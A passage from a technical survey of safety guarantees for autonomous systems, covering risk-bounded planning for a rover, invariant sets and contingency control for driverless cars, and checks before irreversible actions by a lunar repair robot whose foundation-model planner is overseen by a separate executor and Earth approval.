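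On the rover's slope, the "loose" branch has a probability of 0.1. While the estimated risk for the "firm" branch is still zero, the most risk allowed in the "loose" branch is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. The search therefore immediately removes crossing a loose slope, which has a risk of 0.3. A steep shortcut with a risk of 0.15 would remain at first. Once the search has calculated that the "firm" branch uses 0.009 of the 0.02 limit, the most risk allowed in the "loose" branch falls to (0.02 − 0.009) / 0.1 = 0.11, so the search removes the shortcut too and keeps the detour. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) emphasize in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that passing this test does not prove that an action is acceptable, so the planner still has to check the actions that remain.

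When the search finishes, RAO* has found the best plan of a fixed length that respects the limit and makes no random choices. Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on autonomous science agents and on power supply restoration, where a controller opens and closes switches to reconnect customers after line faults. Santana's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, combined RAO* with methods for scheduling activities of uncertain duration.

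The amount of computation depends heavily on the estimates. *Vulcan* (2018), which introduces a rival algorithm based on random sampling, points out that good estimates are hard to devise for a poorly known environment. In the worst case, RAO* recalculates its best plan every time it adds a state and goes through every possible plan. A planner can do most of this work in advance. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* prepares a library of manoeuvres and a first plan before the drive, so the car can look up a sequence within its risk limit as other road users move.

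### Dividing an allowance among steps

RAO* lists every possible observation, which is impossible for a vehicle whose position can vary continuously. Such a vehicle may also have to avoid many obstacles at many moments, and no simple formula gives the probability that it avoids them all. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, get around this with Boole's inequality:

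P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

If each A is a collision with one obstacle at one moment, the planner can give each an allowance δ, with the allowances adding up to at most Δ. Any plan that respects every allowance also respects the overall limit. The allowances are easy to enforce when position errors follow a normal distribution and the obstacle has a straight edge, because each allowance is then equivalent to a safety margin of a certain number of standard deviations.

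Suppose the rover drives five legs, each past one boulder, with an overall limit of 0.02 and a standard deviation of half a metre. An equal division gives each leg 0.004 and requires a margin of 1.33 metres everywhere. If only the fifth boulder is in the way and the other four stand in open ground, the planner can give 0.001 to each of the first four legs and 0.016 to the fifth. This widens the first four margins to 1.55 metres without lengthening the route, and reduces the fifth to 1.07 metres. The total is still 0.02, and the route is shorter than with an equal division.

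Ono and colleagues compare this division of risk to the way a racing driver stays well away from the wall on the straight and cuts close to it at the corner. Williams's MIT lecture slides, *Risk-bounded Programming on Continuous State* (2016), describe a way to find such a division. The planner starts with any division and finds the best path for it. It then moves some of the risk allowance from places where the path stays clear of the safety margin to places where it runs along the margin, and finds the best path again. The path's cost never rises from one round to the next.

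The sum of the allowances can overestimate the probability of failure because it counts a run with two collisions twice. If no run can have more than one, the sum is exact. If n collisions always happen together, the true probability of failure is Δ/n, and the vehicle takes a longer route than the limit requires. Ono and colleagues consider most practical problems closer to the exact case. For independent collisions and a limit of 1%, they estimate the true probability at about 0.99%. The inequality holds however the failures depend on one another, whereas the benefit of adding a check to the backup depended entirely on how the failures were related. The bound relies on each separate probability being correct, and Ono and colleagues calculate these from a linear model of motion with normally distributed errors.

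### Stopping the search early

An optimistic estimate of a plan's probability of failure can justify rejecting the plan but not accepting it. This matters for a system that plans while it runs, because it may have to act before the search has finished.

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which stopping RAO* early is dangerous. The plan's risk must not exceed 2/3, and there are two bad states, x and y. When the search stops, it has explored x but not another state, u, and its optimistic estimate of the risk from u is zero. The best plan so far therefore appears to have a risk of 1/4, the probability of reaching x. The unexplored part adds another 1/2, so the true risk is 3/4, but the system could not have detected this from the algorithm's own figures. The example does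 not contradict the guarantee for RAO*, which covers only completed searches.

To address this, RAMCP also keeps an upper bound on the plan's probability of failure. The bound starts at 1 and falls only when a simulated run succeeds. The algorithm then calculates the exact probability of that run's history and subtracts it from the bound.

| Explored so far | Optimistic estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
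| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing after "firm" | 0.009 | 0.109 |
| Also the detour after "loose" | 0.014 | 0.014 |

After the second row, the optimistic estimate is already within the limit of 0.02. If the rover started driving then, and crossed a loose slope because it had no better plan, its true risk would be 0.039. A rover that used the upper bound of 0.109 instead would keep searching.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the probability of failure for the rest of the run is at most the larger of u, the bound when the first search ends, and α, the limit. If some plan can meet the limit, the failure probability converges to a value within it given enough time. If u is above α, the system can report that it cannot guarantee staying within the limit, and it takes the action with the lowest bound.

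But a short search may leave u close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. The algorithm also assumes that the system can observe its rewards, and it calculates beliefs exactly, which is slow. Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on a robot in a maze, with 67,584 states in the largest version, and allowed five seconds for the first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one. In the larger mazes, this was too little time to find a near-optimal plan. They describe the guaranteed figure as roughly a lower bound on the observed failures, presumably by mistake, since their theorem makes it an upper bound. Six years later, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) still judged that planners able to stop at any time fell short of reliable and safe autonomy.

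Unlike RAO*, RAMCP also allows random choices, which can raise the reward a great deal. In the large maze with a limit of 0.41, plans with random choices earned 1,167 on average and plans without them earned 645. If the rover crossed regardless of the sensor reading on a random 24% of its runs, its average risk would be exactly 0.02, which meets the limit. But on some of those runs it would drive onto a slope that it had just measured as loose.

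### A safe average with a dangerous branch

The same thing can happen without random choices. If the rover's limit were 0.04, the plan to cross regardless of the sensor reading would meet it, with a 0.039 probability of failure. But one time in ten, the sensor would read "loose" and the rover would follow the plan and cross with a 30% chance of failure.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object to chance constraints for this reason. In their example, the system must be safe with probability at least 0.7, and three equally likely observations lead to branches that are safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the plan passes even though one branch is unsafe with probability 0.9. They propose testing each branch separately. A branch passes if every belief along it is safe with at least a set probability, and the plan passes if the total probability of its passing branches is high enough.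 The plan in the example fails if every branch must pass.

For the rover, requiring a 95% chance of success on every branch would allow the detour and forbid crossing a loose slope, which is probably what its operators want. But that requirement alone would guarantee only that the whole plan's risk is at most 5%, not 2%. Requiring 98% on every branch would also rule out the detour, leaving the rover with no permitted action after it reads "loose" unless it can safely stay where it is. Operators who care about both the average and the worst branch therefore need one limit on the whole plan's risk and another on each branch's.

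Chance constraints become harder to satisfy as plans get longer. Zhitnikov and Indelman also count this as a drawback, but it seems to be a merit. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 1% chance of a collision, every step meets a 99% safety requirement, yet the plan has a 63% chance of at least one collision. A limit on the whole plan's probability of collision accounts for this accumulated risk, but not for the risk that builds up over many separately planned decisions.

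In a 2025 poster, JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates robotic spacecraft, makes a related criticism of an older kind of constrained planning. JPL argues that this planning violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal when the system gets there. A rover breaks this principle if it crosses the loose slope because its original plan allows it, even though it would avoid the slope if it planned again. JPL proposes applying the constraint recursively, so that it binds at later decisions too.

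### Severity

A chance constraint ignores how severe a failure is, but setting separate limits for different kinds of failure can partly correct this. Ono and colleagues describe a small automated aircraft whose passengers accept a 1% chance of missing their timed stops but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Failures within each category still count equally, however severe they are.

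Two methods from 2026 use the average of the worst outcomes instead. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) changes the planning recursion so that each step averages only the worst fraction of possible outcomes. It proves a bound on the error in a plan's calculated value, which depends on the fraction chosen, the number of branches and the length of the plan. In benchmark tests, its planners had less severe bad outcomes than ordinary planners.

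*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies the measure only to uncertainty about the current state. If the rover may be either on solid rock or at the edge of a drop, the cost of its next move is averaged over the worst fraction of these possibilities. Costs add up across steps as usual, so an existing planner needs only a new cost calculation. The estimation error also does not grow as the worst fraction shrinks. However, the method still takes an ordinary average over later observations, so it gives no extra weight to bad luck in them. Both methods make a plan more cautious, but neither keeps the probability of failure below a stated limit.

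### Wrong probabilities and missing events

The rover's figure of 0.014 assumed that the sensor never mistakes loose soil for firm. Suppose that one slope in ten really is loose, but two loose slopes in five read as firm. The rover then crosses 4% of all slopes in the false belief that they are firm, and takes the detour on 6%:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.024.

The plan now exceeds the limit, but the planner still calculates a failure probability of 0.014. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the rover has a perfect sensor. The plan stays within the limit as long as the sensor misreads no more than 24% of loose slopes.

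If the operators know the error rate, they can put it in the model, and the planner may find another precaution. Taking a second reading, and detouring if either one is "loose", lowers the risk to 0.018, provided the two readings err independently. If a layer of dust causes the same error both times, the risk stays at 0.024. A rover can also improve its probability estimates as it drives. Lamarre (2025) plans routes over terrain whose difficulty is uncertain but correlated from place to place, so the difficulty of one stretch changes the estimates for the stretches ahead.

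*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) goes further by not assuming that the model of the robot's motion is correct. It guarantees that the robot completes its task safely with at least a chosen probability, if its planning problems come independently from one fixed distribution. This probability is an average over those problems, so it can be lower for some of them. For example, if only one site in ten is sandy, a robot with a 2% limit on failure could fail at one sandy site in five and never anywhere else. The guarantee would not apply if operators sent the robot to a desert, because its problems would no longer come from the same distribution.

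The model effectively assigns zero probability to any event it leaves out. The rover's model includes firm and loose soil but not rockfall or software faults. Boole's inequality can roughly account for such events by adding their total probability to the plan's risk. The detour plan's risk is 0.006 below the limit, so the plan still meets the limit if the omitted events have a total probability of at most 0.006. The operators would have to estimate that total from another source, such as records of earlier missions. The alternative is to guarantee safety against every disturbance within a stated range, without using probabilities.

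## Proofs that a safe fallback stays available

Many proofs about driverless cars show that a car which starts with a safe fallback will still have one after every later step, provided that the car, the road and the other road users stay within stated limits. These proofs don't depend on how likely each event is, just as a driver who keeps enough distance to stop doesn't need to know how likely the car in front is to brake. The probability of failure is zero within the limits, but the proofs give no figure for it outside them, so their value depends on how realistic the limits are.

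*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. It defines a "contingency" as an event that upsets a plan, and treats it as a sudden switch from one mode to another. The switch may change how the car moves (a burst tyre), what it can observe (a failed camera) or which positions are safe (a pedestrian stepping into the lane). Engineers know in advance that the event can happen, but not when.

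The ideal controller would drive as well as possible while keeping the probability of ever entering an unsafe state below a chosen limit. This chance constraint has no time limit, and there are too many possible sequences of modes to solve the problem exactly. Reactive methods simplify it by assuming that the car knows its current mode and that the mode will last. Proactive methods plan for several modes before the car knows which one it will face.

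### States from which the car can still stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres.

If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car can continue briefly and still stop in time. At 20 metres it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

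The states from which the car can still stop form an invariant set, which is a set of states in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. A set of safe states is invariant in this sense if, for every state x in it, there is a possible command u such that

f(x, u) is also in the set,

where f(x, u) is the state that follows. Braking keeps the car in the set, and once the car has stopped it can stay where it is. (While the car is reacting, the reaction time it has left replaces the 0.3 seconds in the formula.) The states outside the largest such set are those from which failure is unavoidable, whatever the controller does.

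A mode switch can instantly move a car across this boundary. On ice, where the car brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 4.5 + 56.25 = 60.75 metres to stop. A car 40 metres from the obstacle has plenty of room on a dry road, but on ice it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Under a proof made for the dry road, the car could come as close as 23.25 metres before braking, and on ice it would then hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

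The car might also swerve. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff calculate the time a car needs to move one lane (3.5 metres) sideways. The table applies their formula with the same reaction time and uses the braking limits as sideways limits.

| | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Ice (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to stop from 15 m/s | 23 m | 61 m |
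| Distance to swerve one lane at 15 m/s | 21 m | 33 m |
| Highest speed that allows a stop within 40 m | 20 m/s | 12 m/s |

Distance and speed describe this car well enough to find its invariant set by hand, but real vehicles need more variables. One exact method finds the largest invariant set by working backwards from the failure states, though according to Zheng and colleagues the calculation becomes intractable at around five variables. Engineers therefore usually prove safety for a smaller set, so the car sometimes brakes when it could safely have continued.

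### Filters, backup controllers and verified stops

A safety filter sits between the planner and the car and changes the planner's command as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − planned command)²

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where u must be a command the car can physically carry out. The function h is a safety margin that is positive inside the invariant set and zero at its edge. Control engineers call a suitable h a control barrier function. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, limits how much of the margin the car may use up in one step.

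For the car on the dry road, the margin h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the filter runs every tenth of a second. When the obstacle is 43.25 metres away, the margin is 20 metres. Keeping a constant speed would reduce it to 18.5 by the next run, which is above the required 18, so the filter does not change the command. At 33.25 metres the margin is 10, and a constant speed would reduce it to 8.5, below the required 9. The smallest sufficient change is to brake at about 1.8 m/s², if the brakes respond at once. With γ set to 1, the filter would not intervene until the margin was below 1.5 metres, and it would soon have to brake at more than 5 m/s².

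The guarantee holds only if some possible command always satisfies the constraint. Zheng and colleagues warn that a margin with this property is hard to construct for complex driving, and that a faulty one can leave the filter with no permitted command in an emergency, such as when another car cuts in aggressively.

A coarser method is to switch to a backup controller. The car follows its planner while h is at least some buffer δ, and otherwise the backup takes over and performs a manoeuvre such as hard braking. The buffer has to cover the most margin the car can lose between two checks. In the example, that is 1.5 metres at constant speed, or about 2.1 metres if the car is accelerating at 2 m/s². Engineers then only need to prove that the backup is safe, however complicated the planner is. However, switching makes the driving abrupt, and near the edge of the safe set the car may switch rapidly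 back and forth between the two controllers.

Both designs need an invariant set computed beforehand. A predictive filter computes much of this set while the car drives. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) applies a proposed command only if it can do so safely, which it checks using a continually updated safety plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves, for linear systems, that a small invariant set is enough to start from. If every plan ends in that set, the states from which such a plan exists also form an invariant set. For the car, the small set could contain only states in which it is standing still. Planning extends the set to every state from which the car can stop within the time the plan covers.

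Sometimes the car cannot continue its trip at all, and the fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. The car then has to reach the stop in a finite time and stay safe on the way. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff describe a planner that always keeps such an emergency manoeuvre ready. Pek and Althoff develop the idea into a routine that runs several times a second:

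1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction program works out every place that the others could legally reach.
3. The verifier finds the last moment on the trajectory from which a safe escape still exists.
4. It attaches an escape trajectory that begins at that moment and ends in a state where the car can remain safe.
5. If this succeeds, the car follows the new trajectory. Otherwise it keeps to the previous one, including the escape at its end.

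The proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. If it is following a verified trajectory in one cycle, in the next it either has a new verified trajectory or can continue with the old one, so it always has a safe way to proceed. The proof does not depend on the quality of the proposed trajectories, so Pek and Althoff could test the routine with a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side.

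Engineers still have to decide how hard the car should brake during the escape manoeuvre. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same kind of induction and chooses 4 m/s² as a compromise. From 15 m/s, the car then needs about 33 metres to stop instead of 23. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the car runs out of room for it sooner and so has to start the manoeuvre more often.

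### Planning for several futures at once

A reactive method does not help if the event itself makes failure unavoidable. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, drove a test car into a left turn covered in polished ice. With an ordinary controller, no manoeuvre could have kept the car safe once it reached the ice, so it would have had to approach the turn differently.

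Model predictive control plans a number of steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The contingency version makes a contingent plan with one branch for each future it considers. Before the car can tell two futures apart, their branches must contain identical commands:

command at step k in branch s = command at step k in branch s′,

for every step k before the car can distinguish s from s′. Without this rule, the plan could brake for a pedestrian whom the car has not yet seen, and only in the future where the pedestrian exists. Zheng and colleagues also require each branch to end in an invariant set, so that the car is not left in a hopeless position just after the plan runs out.

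Suppose a parked van hides the pavement beside a crossing until the car is 15 metres away. On a dry road, the car can stop in 15 metres from at most 11.7 m/s. The shared part of the plan therefore slows the car to that speed by the time the view opens, which keeps stopping available as a fallback. The plan then splits into one branch that stops at the crossing if someone is there and another that accelerates across it if nobody is. A planner limited to a single list of commands for both futures would stop at the crossing even when nobody was there.

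Alsterda and colleagues used the simplest possible tree, with one plan for snow and one for ice that share only their first command. The car carries out that command and then makes two new plans, so it never has to choose between them. If it meets ice, the later plans account for it. The emergency plan ignores comfort because it only has to be feasible. To keep it available, the car swung wide before the turn and then steered in early, which made the curve gentler. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) calls such a controller "selectively robust" because it protects against an identified hazard but not against every possible combination of things that could go wrong.

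Sharing only one command is optimistic, however. The first steps in Alsterda and colleagues' plans last 20 milliseconds, so the emergency plan is realistic only if the car can respond almost as soon as it touches the ice.

### Why a safe plan still exists at the next step

The induction for a branching plan starts from a tree in which every branch is safe and ends in an invariant set. The controller carries out the first command, which all the branches share. The rest of each branch is still a safe plan, but one step shorter. Because each branch ends in an invariant set, there is a further command that keeps the car in that set for one more step. Adding this command to each branch restores the tree to its full length. The controller may find a better tree, but it has at least this one, and the same argument applies at the next step. A safe tree therefore exists at every step, which control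 engineers call recursive feasibility.

This argument has a gap if new events can occur at any time. The tree at the next step may need to include a future that the old tree left out, such as a pedestrian who steps out just after the old plan would have ended. The branch in which nobody has stepped out yet must therefore end in a state that is safe even if somebody steps out then, so it is not enough for that state to lie in a set that is invariant only while the current mode lasts.

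*A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021) deals with systems that switch modes at random. It requires the next state to stay in the set whichever mode comes next. It also discusses a looser definition that counts only the modes with a nonzero probability of following the current one. This can make the set larger because fewer modes have to be considered. For example, a burst tyre will not repair itself during the drive, so a switch back to the intact-tyre mode can be ignored.

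The simple induction also assumes that the car ends up exactly where the plan predicted. Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning*, remove this assumption for a controller with two plans. A cautious plan allows for every disturbance within a stated range. A performance plan uses a model that the car improves with data as it drives. The two plans share their first command, and the proof that a valid pair always exists is short:

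1. After any disturbance within the range, the cautious planner can find a new plan. Geurts and colleagues assume this, and standard methods can ensure it.
2. The constraints on the performance plan are no stricter than those on the cautious plan, and the learned correction to the model stays within the same range. The new cautious plan is therefore acceptable as a performance plan too.
3. The controller can use the cautious plan in both roles, so it has a valid pair.

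If the learned correction might leave the range, the controller can treat the constraints on the performance plan as preferences rather than requirements. The guarantee then depends only on the assumption in step 1, so a badly wrong learned model may make the car drive poorly but cannot make the cautious plan unavailable. Geurts and colleagues point out that several earlier versions of contingency control had no such formal guarantee.

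The reactive and proactive approaches therefore depend on each other. A branching plan covers only a limited time and relies on an invariant set at the end of that time, while a filter or backup controller relies on something else to keep the car out of states where no response would help. Zheng and colleagues expect future vehicles to combine a slower branching planner with a fast filter.

### When the car notices too late

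Most of these proofs assume that the car recognises a change of mode immediately. Zheng and colleagues object that real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration. At 15 m/s, a car travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay, which increases its stopping distance on a dry road from 23 to 31 metres. False alarms are also a problem, because a reactive car may brake for a pedestrian who does not exist.

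One remedy is to replace the single switch between "working" and "failed" with a safety margin that grows as the car's measurements become less certain, so that the car slows gradually as its sensors get worse. This only works if the car estimates the uncertainty correctly. If a camera's distance readings are wrong by up to 6 metres and the car allows for only 2, the margin is 4 metres too small and the car has no sign of the error.

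A branching planner can instead assume that the futures will take longer to tell apart, and keep the branches together until then. At the crossing behind the van, allowing an extra half second to recognise a pedestrian lowers the safe speed from 11.7 to 9.4 m/s. The car has to approach at the lower speed every time, whether or not anyone is there. If the branches never separated, the plan would have to suit every future at once, and the car would again have to stop at every crossing.

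Planners can also set the branching time during the drive. Some branch once the predicted futures differ enough, a test that is quick to calculate but depends on a hand-tuned threshold. Others calculate the last moment at which every future still has a safe continuation. This gives a stronger guarantee but tends to be cautious because it assumes the worst case. Zheng and colleagues also describe a system that uses a language model to interpret unfamiliar scenes. When a fast test detects an anomaly, the planner keeps several fallbacks available while the slower language model selects one.

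These proofs don't help if the car never recognises the danger. Pek and Althoff's prediction program assumes that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view. Zheng and colleagues find that the field has formal guarantees against physical hazards but none for interpreting a complex scene correctly.

### When the model is wrong

The icy road is an example of model mismatch, a difference between the real system or environment and the model the proof relies on. A safety filter gives no protection if its model also leaves out ice, because it will calculate a sufficient safety margin and let the car continue.

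The model can include ice, either as a separate mode or by assuming the weakest braking that could occur, but the car must then drive more slowly. A car that can see 40 metres ahead may drive at 20 m/s if the road is certain to be dry, but only at 12 m/s if there could be ice. At the crossing behind the van, the limit falls from 11.7 to 7.2 m/s. Few passengers would accept this on a warm day, so the car needs some way to assess when ice is possible, and its safety then depends on that assessment.

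Even a model that includes ice can be inaccurate. Alsterda and colleagues used a simplified tyre model that sometimes predicted more grip than the ice provided. Their controller also treated the edge of the road as a soft constraint, meaning that it penalised crossing the edge heavily but did not forbid it, and the car drifted 20 centimetres over. This was far better than the ordinary controller's result, but a proof with hard constraints would have guaranteed no crossing at all.

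The invariant set may also be inexact. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, note that engineers cannot in general compute the exact set for a nonlinear system, and that the classic guarantees fail with an approximate one. The induction fails because the extra command it adds to the plan may not exist. Their controller moves the requirement to be in the set earlier in the plan at each time step, rather than requiring every new plan to end there. The guarantee can then rest on a weaker assumption about the set. If the controller detects a risk of violating a constraint, it safely abandons the task, so the robot sometimes gives up a task it could have finished.

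### When other road users break the rules

A car on a public road has no invariant set without some assumption about other road users, since another driver can hit it even when it is standing still. Pek and Althoff assume that other road users obey traffic law. They argue that if a collision still happens, the car's makers can show that someone else broke the law. The guarantee is therefore that the car will not cause a collision, which is weaker than a guarantee that no collision will occur.

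Suppose two cars are driving at 15 m/s and can both brake at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car needs a gap of only 4.5 metres to cover its reaction time, because both then travel the same distance while braking. If the front car instead runs into a queue and stops instantly, the rear car covers the 4.5 metres before its brakes act and hits the wreck at full speed. Pek and Althoff mention this kind of crash and do not regard the rear car as accountable. A 23-metre gap would prevent the crash, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

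If a car's planner assumed that others may do anything, the car would never move on an ordinary two-lane road, because oncoming drivers could cross the centre line at any moment and no speed would be safe. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. A milder version is common because reactive methods treat every possible hazard as an immediate threat.

Probabilistic relaxation lets the car ignore sufficiently unlikely behaviour and intervene only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The car can then drive normally, but the proof depends on the estimate being accurate. If the car estimates that a driver will cut in once in a thousand times and the true figure is once in twenty, the guarantee does not hold.

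It is possible to prove that a plan will always exist even when a constraint is relaxed. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems* (2020) limits risk at each step instead of forbidding every violation, and proves that the controller can meet the limit again at the next step, whichever mode follows. This proof does not guarantee that the total risk stays small, because the risks from each step add up over a drive.

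### When the fallback causes the collision

Records of vehicles in service show that stopping can itself be dangerous. When Pek and Althoff plan for a car to brake in its own lane, they leave out the vehicles behind it because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance.

Suppose the driver behind is also doing 15 m/s, follows at 10 metres, takes a full second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². This driver needs 33.75 metres to stop, while the car in front, braking equally hard, needs only 18.75 once its brakes act. The 15-metre difference exceeds the gap, so the driver runs into the back of the car, even though a verifier that checked only the road ahead would approve the stop. Braking at 4.7 m/s² or less would avoid this collision. If the obstacle ahead is 30 metres away, the car must brake at 4.4 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it, which leaves a narrow range that avoids both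 collisions. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, the car must brake at about 5.5 m/s² or more, so no constant braking avoids both.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) describes an emergency stop for a car that may lose all its electronics at once. While the electronics work, a computer sets a hydraulic valve every quarter of a second to the braking force that would be best if they failed before the next setting. If they fail, the brakes apply that force without further control. In the paper's example, the car should brake gently enough for the car behind and firmly enough to stay out of the road ahead.

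The calculation doesn't require the probability of a failure, because the setting matters only if one happens. It does have to account for uncertainty about when in the quarter second the failure occurs. At 15 m/s, a failure at the end rather than the start moves the stopping point by 3.75 metres. The computer therefore minimises the expected penalty over all the possible moments, which doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. The car also cannot respond to anything that happens after the failure, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of it while it brakes.

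Every method in this section relies on a safe state the system can reach, such as a standstill, a clear lane or a proper distance behind the next car. Some actions leave no such state. A software agent that has sent a confidential file to the wrong person cannot make the situation safe by stopping, so its safeguards need to work before it sends the file.

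## Proofs about checks made before irreversible actions

An irreversible action is one whose effect the system cannot undo with the means it has. Sending the confidential file is one example, and a repair on the Moon can involve another. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that maintains an unoccupied base near the lunar south pole. A power unit has switched itself off, and it trips again within seconds of being reset because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists one spare, but it doesn't work either. The only good modules are in a neighbouring unit that is still live, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and the link will soon be lost when Earth drops below the horizon.

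A foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, plans the repair. It can diagnose faults that no engineer foresaw, but it makes its plans on the spot, so nobody can verify them before launch. Huang and colleagues' method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), therefore treats the planner as untrusted and lets a separate program, the executor, decide which of its proposals the robot carries out.

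### What the robot knows

The executor describes the base with about 355 statements, such as "this stand is empty", and marks each one true, false or undecided. In symbols, its knowledge state is a function

κ: P → {true, false, undecided},

where P is the set of statements. At the start, only facts that the engineers trust, such as surveyed positions, are marked true or false. The inventory is not among them. The planner receives it as a list of guesses, but neither the inventory nor anything the planner asserts can change a mark.

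Only measurements can settle whether a statement is true or false. After each action, the robot uses its sensors to classify every intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. If it puts down a crate outside the camera's view, the effect is unverified and the corresponding statement becomes undecided, even if it was decided before. Some conditions, such as a unit overheating, can change without any action by the robot, so the executor reads the equipment's telemetry before every action.

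### A formal test of irreversibility

Let s be any state in which the robot may take an action, and s′ any different state that the action can lead to. The action is irreversible if, for every such s and s′,

s is not in Reach(s′),

where Reach(s′) contains the states the robot can get to from s′ using reversible actions that work as intended. The test depends on the robot's own skills, since astronauts could replace the damaged connector. Two of the robot's operations are irreversible: removing a module from a live unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks into place.

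The phrase "for every" makes this definition narrow. The database agent from earlier can undo a deletion in states where it has a backup, so the deletion does not count as irreversible, even in states with no backup. The solution is to split such an action in two. Huang and colleagues treat taking a module out of a dead unit as a reversible swap and taking one out of a live unit as an irreversible removal, and they use telemetry to determine beforehand which it will be.

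*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, uses a definition that is safer for this purpose. An action is undoable only if the system can always return to the exact state it was in before the action, whichever reachable state that was. The unsplit deletion fails this test. Cautious engineers could require checks before every action that isn't undoable.

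### What a measurement costs

Measurements are the precautions in this method, and each takes time.

| Measurement | Time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 0 s | none |
| Question about a camera image | 0.02 s | none |
| Reading the serial plate at a stand | 5.7 s | none |
| Putting down a held item, reading its plate and picking it up | 153.6 s | none |
| Request to Earth | 308.5 s | 308.5 s before Earth sets |

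Messages between the robot and Earth take 4.27 seconds each way, and a flight controller takes 300 seconds to review the request. If Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the robot has to send the request by 616.5 seconds to get a reply in time. Approval is another precondition of the removal, and the robot can check it only by asking Earth.

### Guessing before reversible actions and measuring before irreversible ones

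The executor handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It reads the telemetry and rejects the action if any precondition is marked false.
2. If the action is reversible, the robot carries it out, even if some preconditions are undecided.
3. If such a guess fails, no later action may rely on the same guess until a measurement has settled it.
4. If the action is irreversible, the robot carries it out only if every precondition is marked true.
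5. If some are undecided, the executor finds the cheapest set of measurements that would settle them all, and the robot takes these first.
6. If no such set exists, or Earth refuses a request, the robot stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold.

For a set U of undecided preconditions, the cost in step 5 is

c*(U) = the smallest possible sum of c(σ),

where the measurements σ together settle everything in U and each one starts before its deadline. Few preconditions are undecided at once, so the executor can try every combination. The order matters too. At 614 seconds, a robot that read a serial plate before contacting Earth would finish reading at 619.7 seconds, too late to send the request.

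In the repair, the robot tries the reset, assuming it will work, and loses a few seconds when it doesn't. It then asks Earth for approval and removes the failed module from the dead unit while it waits. It touches the live unit only if approval arrives.

### The two older rules

AKR combines the ways two earlier planners act. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner for actions with random outcomes. The planner ignores the probabilities, plans as if it could choose each outcome, and plans again when an outcome differs from the plan. An earlier version, which assumed that every action would have its most likely outcome, won the 2004 international competition for probabilistic planners. But neither version tries to avoid actions that might lead to a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, and both failed most of their trials on the 2004 problems where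 avoiding dead ends mattered.

*Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) introduces the K-replanner, which also makes convenient assumptions when it plans, but takes an action only if its preconditions are known to be true. It follows each plan until an observation confirms or refutes an assumption, and then plans again. Bonet and Geffner prove that it reaches the goal in a restricted class of problems, provided that the system can get from any reachable state to any other. They acknowledge that optimistic planning is a poor idea when the system can't return to an earlier state.

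| Rule | Preconditions of a reversible action | Preconditions of an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | not known to be false | not known to be false |
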